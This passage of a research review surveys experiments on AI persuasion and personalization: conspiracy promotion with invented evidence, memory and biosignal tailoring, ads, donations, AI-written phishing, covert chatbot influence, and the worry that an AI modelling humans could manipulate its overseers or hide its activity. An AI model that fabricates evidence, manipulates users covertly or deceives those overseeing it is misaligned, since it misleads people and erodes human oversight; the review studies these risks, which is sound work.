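The same method can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI then argued for or against it. In a separate check, about 91% of the theories were rated false.

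| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from it, and its standard safeguards made little difference. In one conversation, a participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence, after which the participant was 99% confident. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected its own falsehoods, brought that down to 10%. Such corrections generally worked well, and in the first of the four studies they left people believing the theory less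 than at the start.

The newer models in the bottom three rows had explicit permission to invent evidence, and 41% of Claude's claims in favor of conspiracy theories were false, as were 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but had little effect on how well it debunked them. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all, often because sticking to the facts led it to argue against the theory. In the rest, it was still about 64% as persuasive as the standard version.

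It did this largely with true statements. An AI can pick out the suspicious facts, leave out the context and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study. This is still manipulation because it deceives people, and a fact-checker who looked at one claim at a time would miss it.

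These experiments varied which side the AI took and how honest it had to be, but not what it knew about the person, so they don't show whether the participants' own descriptions made the deception more effective. The descriptions might have helped, because someone who explains what makes them suspicious gives the AI a specific suspicion to reinforce. In the chemtrails conversation, the participant's worries grew as GPT-4o confirmed them.

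### What someone thinks and who they are

*Dialogues on Democracy* is one of the few projects to test both kinds of knowledge together. In its first experiment, one group of Republicans talked to an AI that had their reasons for believing in election fraud. Another group talked to an AI that also had a summary of each person's values and was asked to work them into its arguments without making it obvious. The instructions were otherwise nearly the same.

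Adding the values brought no benefit. In Hopkins and colleagues' preregistered sample, people's confidence in their own claims fell by 2.4 points with the reasons alone and by 1.4 with the reasons and the values, both relative to the flat statement. The difference could easily be due to chance, and with standard errors of about 1 point on each figure, the experiment could easily have missed a small gain. Still, it isn't obvious how an AI that already has someone's reasons for believing the election was stolen would use the fact that they care about family and fairness.

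Background facts did predict who held some of these beliefs. After both assassination stories, Republicans believed the conspiracy theories more strongly than Democrats did. But Costello, Rabb and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the dialogue worked better on one party than the other. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled their four studies, they found no reliable link between a person's politics, religiosity, race or age and how far the AI moved them. Trust in AI was the best predictor, and people who trusted it more moved further in both directions. People also moved about twice as far on the idea that 9/11 was an inside job as on the idea of a cover-up at Area 51, the secret US air base.

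A propagandist with a database of people might use it to choose whom to talk to, and their trust in AI would be more useful for this than their age. The database would help less with deciding what to say. Two retired conservatives from the same town may have identical profiles and both think the 2020 election was stolen, one because of a video of a ballot box and the other because of a late jump in the count. A rebuttal that persuades one may not persuade the other.

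Stated reasons are easy to get, since people who argue with a chatbot tend to volunteer them, but those reasons don't help with persuasion on unrelated topics. A person's age can be used to tailor messages on any subject, while their reasons for doubting the moon landing are of no use to a company selling shoes.

The reasons people give may also not be the ones that move them. Many psychologists have argued that conspiracy theories meet a need, such as the need to feel in control or to feel special, and that the evidence is an afterthought. If such needs fully explained these beliefs, rebutting the evidence should have achieved very little. The fall of about 20% suggests that many believers are persuaded partly by the evidence. About 80% of the belief remained, which could mean that the AI answered the wrong reasons, answered the right ones badly, or never heard some of the reasons people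 had.

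## Memory, manner and bodily signals in AI assistants

People who use an AI assistant every day volunteer far more about themselves than participants in experiments do when a researcher asks them to write down their reasons. Over a year, someone might ask a chatbot about a sick parent, a mortgage and a row with a brother, and in doing so tell it things that surveys don't cover.

Assistants learn about their users in several ways. Users can write standing instructions about themselves, which ChatGPT calls "custom instructions". The assistant can also keep notes on past chats, usually called memories, or read data from other apps. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature from June 2026 that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

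A memory can work much like the profiles in earlier experiments, as text that software adds to the model's prompt. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built a simple version for *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study separate from the one on manipulation. After each conversation, a model summarized what the user had said and merged the summary with its earlier notes, and the chatbot received the updated notes the next day. The researchers told the model to record details, such as that someone "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" and not just that they like it. Unlike a survey profile, these notes grow with use and can include a person's problems and reasons in their own words.

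Four experiments from 2026 each tested part of this knowledge.

| Study | People | What the personalized AI had | What the comparison AI already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 240 | Demographics and values, personality scores, or both | The person's choice and their reasons for it |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Job or field of study, and hobbies | The person's questions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Notes on earlier conversations, or answers to a long survey | Whatever the person wrote that day |
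| Wei and colleagues | 24 | Heart rate and pupil size | The person's stated view and replies |

The more the comparison AI already had, the less the personal data could add.

### Personal facts around a fixed argument

Rahman and colleagues asked American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymous, and a sensible investor could have put them in any order. Participants explained their ranking and then discussed it with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which argued for one of the six possible orders. Software had assigned that order without regard to the participant's ranking.

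The AI used the same facts and followed the same six steps with every participant, and it had each person's ranking and reasons. For half of the participants, it also had details such as their age, job, income, household, location and values, and had to tie every reply to a concrete fact about the participant's life. For example, when it compared its top two stocks, it used the person's income and household to explain what was at stake.

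Of the people who got these personal arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also had about twice the odds of moving further toward the AI's order (odds ratio 2.04, confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). That is a large gain over an AI that already had everyone's reasons, and one of the clearest results so far in favor of personalization.

However, the personal facts produced no gain on another measure in the same experiment, in which participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. After the conversation, the gap between their ratings of the AI's first and last choices had shifted in the AI's favor by 27.6 points with the personal facts and 27.4 without them. The margin of error on the difference between these two shifts is about 10 points. Relative to the spread of people's answers, an effect as large as the one on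 rankings would have been about 12 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the lack of a gain. No money depended on the ranking, and the personal facts may have made people more willing to reorder three similar stocks without changing how much they wanted to own any of them.

Yazan and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 and kept the arguments fixed, but personal framing didn't make them more persuasive. Their British participants read about flood barriers for an invented city, where experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In the personalized version, it said it would explain things in terms of the person's background, and used analogies from their work or hobbies. The warm version added praise and emojis.

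| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalized | 11.5 | 60.3% |
| Neutral, personalized | 4.4 | 54.2% |
| Warm, not personalized | 4.0 | 57.5% |
| Warm, personalized | 8.2 | 56.4% |

After adjustment for differences between participants, personal framing made the neutral assistant 7.6 points less persuasive (interval 1.0 to 14.2). It made the warm assistant 4.1 points more persuasive, but that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both tones, the effect was −1.7 points (interval −6.4 to 2.9). None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

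The neutral assistant may have become less persuasive partly because personalization diluted its argument. Its personalized answers were 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the budget. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the warm assistant's answers grew by the same amount without becoming less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal references may suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place from a neutral one.

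The two experiments may have produced different results because the personal facts were more relevant in one than in the other. Age and income affect how long people can keep money invested and how much they can afford to lose, but a love of gardening has no bearing on a flood budget. Relevance seemed to matter in the flu-shot experiments too. The flood project was also fictional, so participants had no settled reasons for the assistant to address.

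The results also depended on what was measured. Personal facts changed the investors' decisions but not their ratings. In the flood experiment, personal facts changed the neutral assistant's effect on ratings but not on decisions. A study that recorded only decisions or only ratings could have reached the opposite conclusion.

### Matching the user's manner

An assistant can also adapt its manner to the user, much as the personality-matched ads did. Rahman and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 imitate each person's Big Five profile. With a very extraverted person, it was bold and talkative and used exclamation marks and emojis. The comparison AI used the same flat, plain style with everyone.

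The researchers crossed this with the personal facts, which made four groups of 60. Their published totals imply these shares of people who changed their ranking:

| Style | Without personal facts | With personal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Matched to personality | 43.3% | 63.3% |

Overall, the matched style raised the share from 40.8% to 53.3%, but the increase wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. It also didn't bring people's order closer to the AI's, so at most it made them change their order. It had no detectable effect on liking or trust either.

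Even a clear effect would have been hard to interpret. A livelier AI might do better than a flat one with anyone, and no group had an AI that imitated somebody else's personality, which would have helped to rule this out.

### Memory over five days

Akbulut and colleagues ran the longest of the four experiments. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, with a new topic each day, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot had notes on their earlier conversations. A second group's had a summary of their answers to a survey of about 26 minutes on their personality, values, politics, hobbies and recent life events. The third group's started afresh every day. None of the chatbots had a position to argue for, so the study measured how people responded to advice, not whether they changed their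 beliefs.

Personalization didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, closeness averaged 4.16 without personalization, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. It rose by about 0.15 a day in all three groups. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over the five days, regardless of personalization.

Each day, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, ratings were 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 lower in the survey group than in the group without personalization. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport.

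That can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had no memories yet on the first day, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. But it did have the same instructions to personalize as the survey group's chatbot, and these may have made its advice less appealing. Adding the survey data changed the result by only another 0.05 points. Chance could still have played a part, because this was one of many exploratory comparisons. But the result is a warning for other experiments that add a profile and an instruction to use it at the same time, as all four of these did.

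The survey group's ratings then rose faster than those of the group without personalization, closing about half of the gap by the fifth day.

Memory may also have encouraged people to share more. The researchers used a model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants disclosed, which averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the group without personalization. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the memory group's count grew faster from day to day. The memory group didn't rate its conversations as any more intimate, so people may not have noticed that they were telling the chatbot more. If the effect is real, people will gradually give an assistant with a memory more information to store.

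### Heart rate and pupil size

Headsets, watches and earbuds can collect information that users never put into words. In a study by Wei and colleagues, each participant had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, wearing the same virtual-reality headset throughout. The model argued against one of the participant's opinions, using at most two sentences at a time. In two of the conversations, it also received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

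The model received only crude data on bodily signals. These were the signals' average variation over each turn, from when its message appeared until the person finished replying, and the person's resting levels. The averages didn't identify which argument had quickened someone's pulse, or whether the cause was anger, interest or the effort of thinking up a reply.

Even so, the reported effects were large. While the sensing was secret, participants rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the one without sensing 2.33. Across all four conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position with sensing than without it, on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved at least one point toward the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

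A shift of 0.57 points equals nearly 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, more than twenty times what personal data added in the British study of political conversations. It would be surprising if a rough summary of someone's pulse were that much more useful than their own reasons. The estimate is also very imprecise because there were only 24 participants, and its interval runs from 1 to 18 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

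The effect may also have come from the instructions to adapt, which only the sensing chatbot had. In the preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both the data and the instruction to use them, 15.1% with the instruction alone and 2.8% with the data alone. The data therefore affected the replies, but a model that has to infer emotions from numbers may adapt its tone even if it infers them wrongly. To test whether accuracy matters, researchers could secretly give the model another person's heartbeat data.

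The sensing chatbot also argued differently. It asked a question in 67.9% of its replies, compared with 91.9% for the other chatbot, and more often simply made its case. This difference might have made it more persuasive regardless of the participant's heart activity.

After people were told about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but its effect on opinions didn't detectably change. The disclosure always came halfway through, so the drop in ratings could also reflect fatigue or practice. One participant who knew about the sensing still "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

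### Trust as an indirect route

Knowing personal information about users could make an assistant more influential even if its arguments were no better. People might trust an assistant that seems to know them, and so accept its advice with less scrutiny. For this to happen, personal knowledge has to increase trust, and trust has to make people more likely to go along with the assistant.

Yazan and colleagues estimated both steps. They distinguished emotional trust, or feeling comfortable relying on the assistant, from competent trust, which they measured by asking whether it seemed honest and unbiased. Multiplying the two steps gives the contribution of each kind of trust to persuasion:

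$$\text{competent trust: } -0.20 \times 3.48 \approx -0.7 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{emotional trust: } -0.13 \times (-2.94) \approx +0.4 \text{ points}$$

In each line, the first number is how much personal framing changed trust on a seven-point scale. The second is how many more points of confidence in the experts people lost for each extra point of trust in the assistant. The two contributions add up to about −0.3 points, with an interval from roughly −1.2 to 0.6, so trust can't have added much to the effect of personalization in this experiment. Personal framing didn't reliably change either kind of trust. The link between trust in the assistant and lost confidence in the experts is also uncertain, because people rated their trust after deciding about the budget, and being persuaded may have made them trust the assistant more.

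Trust doesn't seem to explain the investors' decisions either. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, trust in the AI's performance averaged 5.41 out of 7 with the personal facts and 5.25 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liking was slightly lower with the personal facts, but that difference wasn't reliable either. People did report feeling more influenced with the personal facts (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), so they seem to have noticed the effect without thinking any better of the AI.

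In some groups, lower trust even went with greater influence. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones but rated the AI lower on moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity. In the flood experiment, people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often. Asking users whether they trust an assistant is therefore a poor way to measure its influence on them.

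Akbulut and colleagues tested the indirect route with a task after the last conversation. Participants could earn a bonus by listing up to 20 possible uses for a paperclip, with help from an AI assistant. Half of the assistant's 20 suggestions were impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Everyone got the same prewritten list, so personalization could affect the result only through people's general readiness to accept what an AI told them.

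Neither personalized group accepted significantly more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted 0.12 more and the survey group 0.17 more, and the margins of error rule out an increase much larger than half a suggestion. The memory group accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions, which was the only sign of an indirect route in this task. But this was one of many exploratory results, and accepting good suggestions is sensible.

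Trust might still grow when personal knowledge makes an assistant more helpful. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which personalized product recommendations increased trust. They point out that those recommendations matched what users wanted, whereas their own assistant only reworded its arguments.

Memory could also increase an assistant's influence by discouraging people from leaving, since they would have to explain their lives again to a new assistant. In the five-day study, people grew closer to the chatbot with each session, with or without personalization, so an assistant that keeps its users longer might gain influence through that closeness. The experiment couldn't test this because the researchers paid everyone to come back. About 10% of participants dropped out after the first session, with no significant difference between the groups.

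### Longer use and deeper knowledge

By the last day of the five-day study, the memory chatbot had notes on four conversations, or 60 to 80 minutes of talk. The investors talked to their AI for at most ten minutes. None of the four experiments comes close to the months or years of chats a regular user builds up. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks but did not vary what the chatbot knew about them.

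Akbulut and colleagues also note that they didn't test richer sources of information about users, such as emails, calendars and browsing history. They told their chatbot not to speculate about users beyond its notes, although a commercial assistant might do so.

None of the four studies combined memory with an attempt to persuade. The chatbot with a memory did not argue for a position, and the AIs that did had first interacted with the person minutes earlier or, in the headset study, had information about them only from the current conversation. A direct test would recruit people who have used an assistant for a year, have it openly argue for a policy, and switch its memory off for a random half. With about 1,000 people in each half, the experiment could reliably detect a 2-point gain from memory.

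An AI assistant with memory could use the reasons people give in one conversation to persuade them in a later one. A commuter who complains in March that his village has no bus has revealed his main objection to a fuel tax that comes up in November. He would probably mention the bus again anyway, so memory should help more with facts he wouldn't think to mention or would prefer to keep out of the argument.

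## Donations, clicks and other behavior

Nearly all the evidence so far on AI-written messages comes from people's answers to questions, and a person's answer can move ten points on a scale without that person giving any money or changing their vote. Two projects from 2026 tested whether personalized AI messages change what people do. One used small donations, and the other used ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

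### Ten cents for charity

Caffier and colleagues ran their charity experiment twice, with 658 Americans and then with 642. Six charities that funded cancer research shared each person's ten-cent bonus, and a single page showed one short post for each charity. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote three of the posts, and humans wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic, one personalized and one mismatched post.

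The two studies used the same AI posts but different human writers. In Study 1, the writers were 16 students with training in behavioral science, who wrote for all kinds of readers. In Study 2, they were 164 ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves, and the ten most successful won $10 each.

In Study 2, personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic posts 11.1% and mismatched posts 11.0%. Personalized posts received about 23% more than generic ones, a statistically significant difference (*P* = 0.010), but the gain was only a quarter of a cent. In Study 1, personalized posts did no better than generic ones (*P* = 0.69) but beat mismatched ones (*P* = 0.013).

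Caffier and colleagues think personalization worked in Study 2 because the human writers knew their audience better. That may be true of the human posts, but it can't explain any change in the AI's results, because the AI's posts were the same in both studies. The AI's gain from personalized over generic posts was far from significant in Study 1 (*P* = 0.77) and just short of significant in Study 2 (*P* = 0.059). The published standard errors and *P* values imply gains of about 0.07 and 0.27 cents. The combined estimate is roughly 0.15 cents, about a tenth of what an AI post typically received, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. A few demographic facts may therefore have helped the AI raise slightly more money, but the evidence is weak.

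The six posts shared one budget, so even a real gain wouldn't show that personalization makes people more generous. Personalization might not help a charity whose appeal is the only one someone receives.

The stakes were also tiny, as they usually are in this research. AI beat professional fundraisers in the contest run by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, but the donations were fractions of a pound, as Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*.

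### What a wrong profile costs

Mismatched posts received the least money in both studies, but they didn't do reliably worse than generic ones. The *P* value for that difference was 0.11 in Study 1, and in Study 2 the gap was only a tenth of a percentage point. The penalty was much clearer in what people said about the AI's posts. These are the figures from Study 2:

| AI-written post | Reaction (−1 = dislike, 1 = like) | Rated persuasiveness (1–7) |
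|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 0.68 | 4.93 |
| Generic | 0.65 | 4.94 |
| Mismatched | 0.46 | 4.55 |

Caffier and colleagues found that generic posts scored as well as posts personalized with the correct profile. Posts based on the wrong profile scored 0.38 points lower than those based on the correct one (*P* < 0.001), so the whole difference came from the wrong profile lowering ratings. Without the generic posts, this difference would have looked like good evidence for personalization.

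The reactions give an idea of how accurate a charity's data would have to be. A correct profile gained 0.03 points over the generic post, and a wrong one lost 0.19. Personalization therefore breaks even when the profile is right about 86% of the time:

$$0.03q = 0.19(1 - q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.86$$

This is only a rough guide, because the 0.03-point gain could easily be chance. A real charity's mistakes would also usually be milder, since it might get a donor's religion wrong but would rarely get their age, gender and politics wrong too. Caffier and colleagues still advise fundraisers to send generic appeals when they aren't sure of their data.

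### Ads in people's feeds

If personalizing a message mainly helps it get noticed, the benefit should appear in people's feeds, where they can scroll past the message. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* using ads for a *Guardian* travel article.

They had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Llama 3.1 write ads for 20 articles, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people aged 55 or older. The models personalized the ads in three ways:

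- Style: the ad imitated how the audience talks, for example with informal, energetic language for young adults.
- Themes: the ad added ideas that weren't in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Emphasis: the ad picked out parts of the article, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men and the scenery for women.

GPT-4o then scored all 780 ads, and the researchers used the best ones for a single article. They ran a separate test in Britain for each of the four groups, comparing the three personalized ads with a generic ad and the picture alone. Each ad reached between 482 and 816 people. The table shows the percentage who interacted with the ad, for example by liking, sharing or saving it. The last row is an average weighted by the number of people reached.

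| Audience | Picture only | Generic | Style | Themes | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 or older | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |
| All | 21 | 21 | 21 | 23 | 22 |

El Fraihi and colleagues found no overall benefit from any of the three methods of personalizing ads. The only clear effect in their analysis was that imitating an older person's style reduced engagement among older people (*P* = 0.005). Pooling the personalized ads gives an engagement rate of 22.0%, compared with 20.6% for the generic ads, a gain of 1.4 percentage points (interval roughly −0.5 to 3.2).

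The results behind the pooled figure vary somewhat. Women interacted more with all three personalized ads than with the generic one, but the picture with no text did as well as the personalized ads. The generic text may simply have put women off. Across all four groups, the generic text did no better than no text, and if the words hardly mattered, tailoring them couldn't have achieved much.

In a survey of 800 people, the ads ranked differently than in the live test. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing. Among women, 42% chose it, but in the live test it got the lowest engagement of any ad shown to women. Older people thought others their age would prefer the ad in an older person's style, but that ad did worse with older people than the generic one. A campaign that relied on the survey could have picked the wrong ad for both women and older people.

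These results come from one article on one company's platforms, and a like is weak evidence that someone changed their mind. The models were also old by 2026 standards. But an advertiser would face much the same conditions, and knowing someone's age or gender did not reliably help.

### Meta also chooses the audience

Those percentages don't isolate the effect of the wording. Meta's testing tool gave each ad a separate audience, but Meta's software selected who within that audience saw the ad, as Facebook's did in the 2017 experiments.

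El Fraihi and colleagues measured how much an ad's wording can change who sees it. They ran the ads again with no restrictions on age or gender and let Meta's software find an audience. With the picture alone, 63% of the people reached were men. Text in a style meant for women lowered that to 54%, and text in a style meant for men raised it to 64%. Emphasizing the parts of the article likely to interest young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%.

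Tailoring the text to older people backfired. They made up 14% of the audience when the ad was just a picture, but 8% when the text used an older person's style or themes. Emphasizing parts of the article made no difference. Meta's software apparently predicted that older people wouldn't be interested in the ad, even with text written for them.

An advertiser with no data about individuals can reach more women or young people just by changing an ad's text, because Meta has the data and matches ads to people. Among men, young adults and older people, a personalized ad had the lowest cost per interaction, though usually by only a cent or two. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that AI-written text may pose a greater risk by affecting who sees what than by persuading each person who sees it.

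### Targeted phishing

Phishing emails manipulate people into clicking a harmful link. In targeted phishing, the sender researches the victim first. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues had AI look up people online and write each of them an email. Just over half of the recipients clicked, about the same share as for emails written by human experts. For ordinary phishing emails, the share was around one in eight.

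The experiment had no generic email written by the same AI. The ordinary emails differed in both authorship and targeting, so the gap combines the benefit of better writing with the benefit of knowing the victim. Personal knowledge could plausibly matter more here than in a political argument, because a deceptive email, unlike a political message, has to pass as something else, and one about a project the recipient is working on looks legitimate. To measure that benefit separately, researchers would need to send some people a polished AI email with no personal details.

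### Whether AI persuasion is visible outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion on the US midterms in November and found none, though one might expect them if AI can out-argue champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and they lost badly. Polls had also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by Republican ads would have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

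Some campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one, 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied, or about two or three of every thousand voters texted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli was equally unimpressed by foreign propaganda. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

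This is good evidence against very large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones, because a one-point swing from AI ads would be undetectable given a four-point polling error with many possible causes. The spending figure also covers all ads made with AI, whether or not they used personal data, so the defeat of the party that bought most of them is weak evidence about the effect of personalization. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had yet to try many things.

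Two months before the election, Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had given reasons to expect limited effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view that person already holds is harder still. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI's text costs almost nothing to generate, but the estimate includes what a campaign pays to reach people.

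Knowing the audience doesn't obviously solve the attention problem, since the personalized ads in El Fraihi's test didn't reliably attract more interaction.

Velez and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when people aren't made to discuss an issue with a chatbot. Their chatbot made hidden arguments about universal basic income over eight weeks. It had information about many users from the start, because the researchers had asked people who used another assistant to bring a summary of their preferences from it. The hidden arguments shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. A single open conversation shifted support by 21 points.

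Lack of opportunity only partly explains the weaker effect. Even people who received at least one hidden argument moved by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden mentions had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Secrecy itself seems to weaken persuasion, because a chatbot that has to avoid suspicion can't say much.

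### Influence that nobody sees

An obvious reply to Tadepalli is that successful covert influence would be hard to see. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and nobody on the Reddit forum said they suspected AI had written the Zurich comments. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, make a similar argument about chatbots that use information about a user to place undisclosed ads in their answers. Many participants in their research said the AI had influenced their decisions, but people may be poor judges of what influenced them.

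Some recent operations have also been more successful than the ones in OpenAI's first report. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. But publication doesn't mean that readers believed the stories. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) still treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question, even though AI can increase their quantity and quality.

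Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Researchers at Clemson University followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. An opinion survey could miss that kind of success entirely. However, this finding gives little support to the fear that AI will be more persuasive if it knows its target, because a story meant to get everybody talking doesn't need a profile of each reader.

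The reply is weakened by the fact that a lack of evidence would fit equally well with there being no influence. Hidden persuasion can also leave traces. In the eight-week experiment, users of the chatbot rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Few users would notice such a small difference, but a company with millions of them might well detect it in its data.

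Velez and colleagues also suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. This works well if the chatbot gives everyone similar answers. But a chatbot that argued only with users whose stored memories marked them as persuadable would look neutral to an auditor with a new account. Knowledge about users could therefore make covert persuasion harder to detect, even if it didn't make the arguments more convincing.

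## From personal data to the case against human models

Most of the experiments so far gave an AI a few facts about someone and measured how well it argued. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a bigger danger, an advanced AI that might hack into secure systems, hide its activity or manipulate the people in charge of it. They argued that a good psychological model of humans would make all of this much easier, because the AI could infer which mistakes people might make and which loopholes they might overlook.

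They also wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". If an AI predicts people accurately in order to serve them, a small design fault may be enough to make it use those predictions against them. The fault would have to be larger in an AI that knows nothing about people.

Besides the risk of manipulation, Kumar and Garrabrant had another reason for caution, which was that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system. If it knows about transit but not about people, a plan that looks good to the city's engineers probably is good. If it also knows what engineers approve of, it may have made the plan look better while making the train service worse. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. The experiments on personal data have little bearing on this reason,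 which could justify caution even if human models were useless for persuasion.

The post doesn't set out the argument about manipulation in numbered steps, but persuasion experiments can support it only if four claims hold:

1. An AI persuades better when it knows something about its target.
2. The more it knows, the better it persuades.
3. Knowledge helps with manipulation as well as with honest argument.
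4. An AI without human models would lack this power.

### Does more knowledge help more?

The first claim is probably true in a weak sense, since Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.43 points from personal data. That gain is small, but the argument is about AI that knows far more than those models did, and the gain could grow steeply as AI learns more. Whether it would depends on the second claim.

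Few studies have varied how much the AI knows, and Hölbling and colleagues list this among the tests the field still needs. The clearest attempt is by Hackenburg and Margetts, who estimated that each extra attribute of the reader added 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.33. Going from one attribute to nine could therefore have lowered persuasion by about half a point or raised it by 2.6, so the experiment found no reliable increase but couldn't rule out one large enough to be useful.

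Extra attributes such as age and moral values also didn't improve the targeted ads that Tappin and colleagues tested, according to MIT Sloan. Adding Republicans' values to their stated reasons didn't detectably improve the dialogues about election fraud.

The five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues also includes such a test, because the memory chatbot's notes grew every day. If more knowledge made its advice more persuasive, people's willingness to act on that advice should have risen faster than in the group without personalization. The difference was only 0.02 points a day on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.025.

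So no study has clearly found that persuasion rises with the number of facts known about the target. However, counting facts may be the wrong way to measure knowledge. Someone's party already reveals much of their ideology, so learning their ideology as well adds little. Relevance may also matter more than number, as the flu-shot experiments suggested. And even nine attributes fall far short of a good psychological model of a person, so we can infer little from these results about whether knowing much more would help.

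### A game in which knowledge decides

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game that a persuader can hardly win without knowing the target's mind. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. Two of the four missing facts would win the target over, while the other two would make it prefer a different proposal.

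The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and keep quiet about the others. If a persuader picks facts at random *n* times, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is:

$$P(n) = \frac{7^n - 2 \times 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

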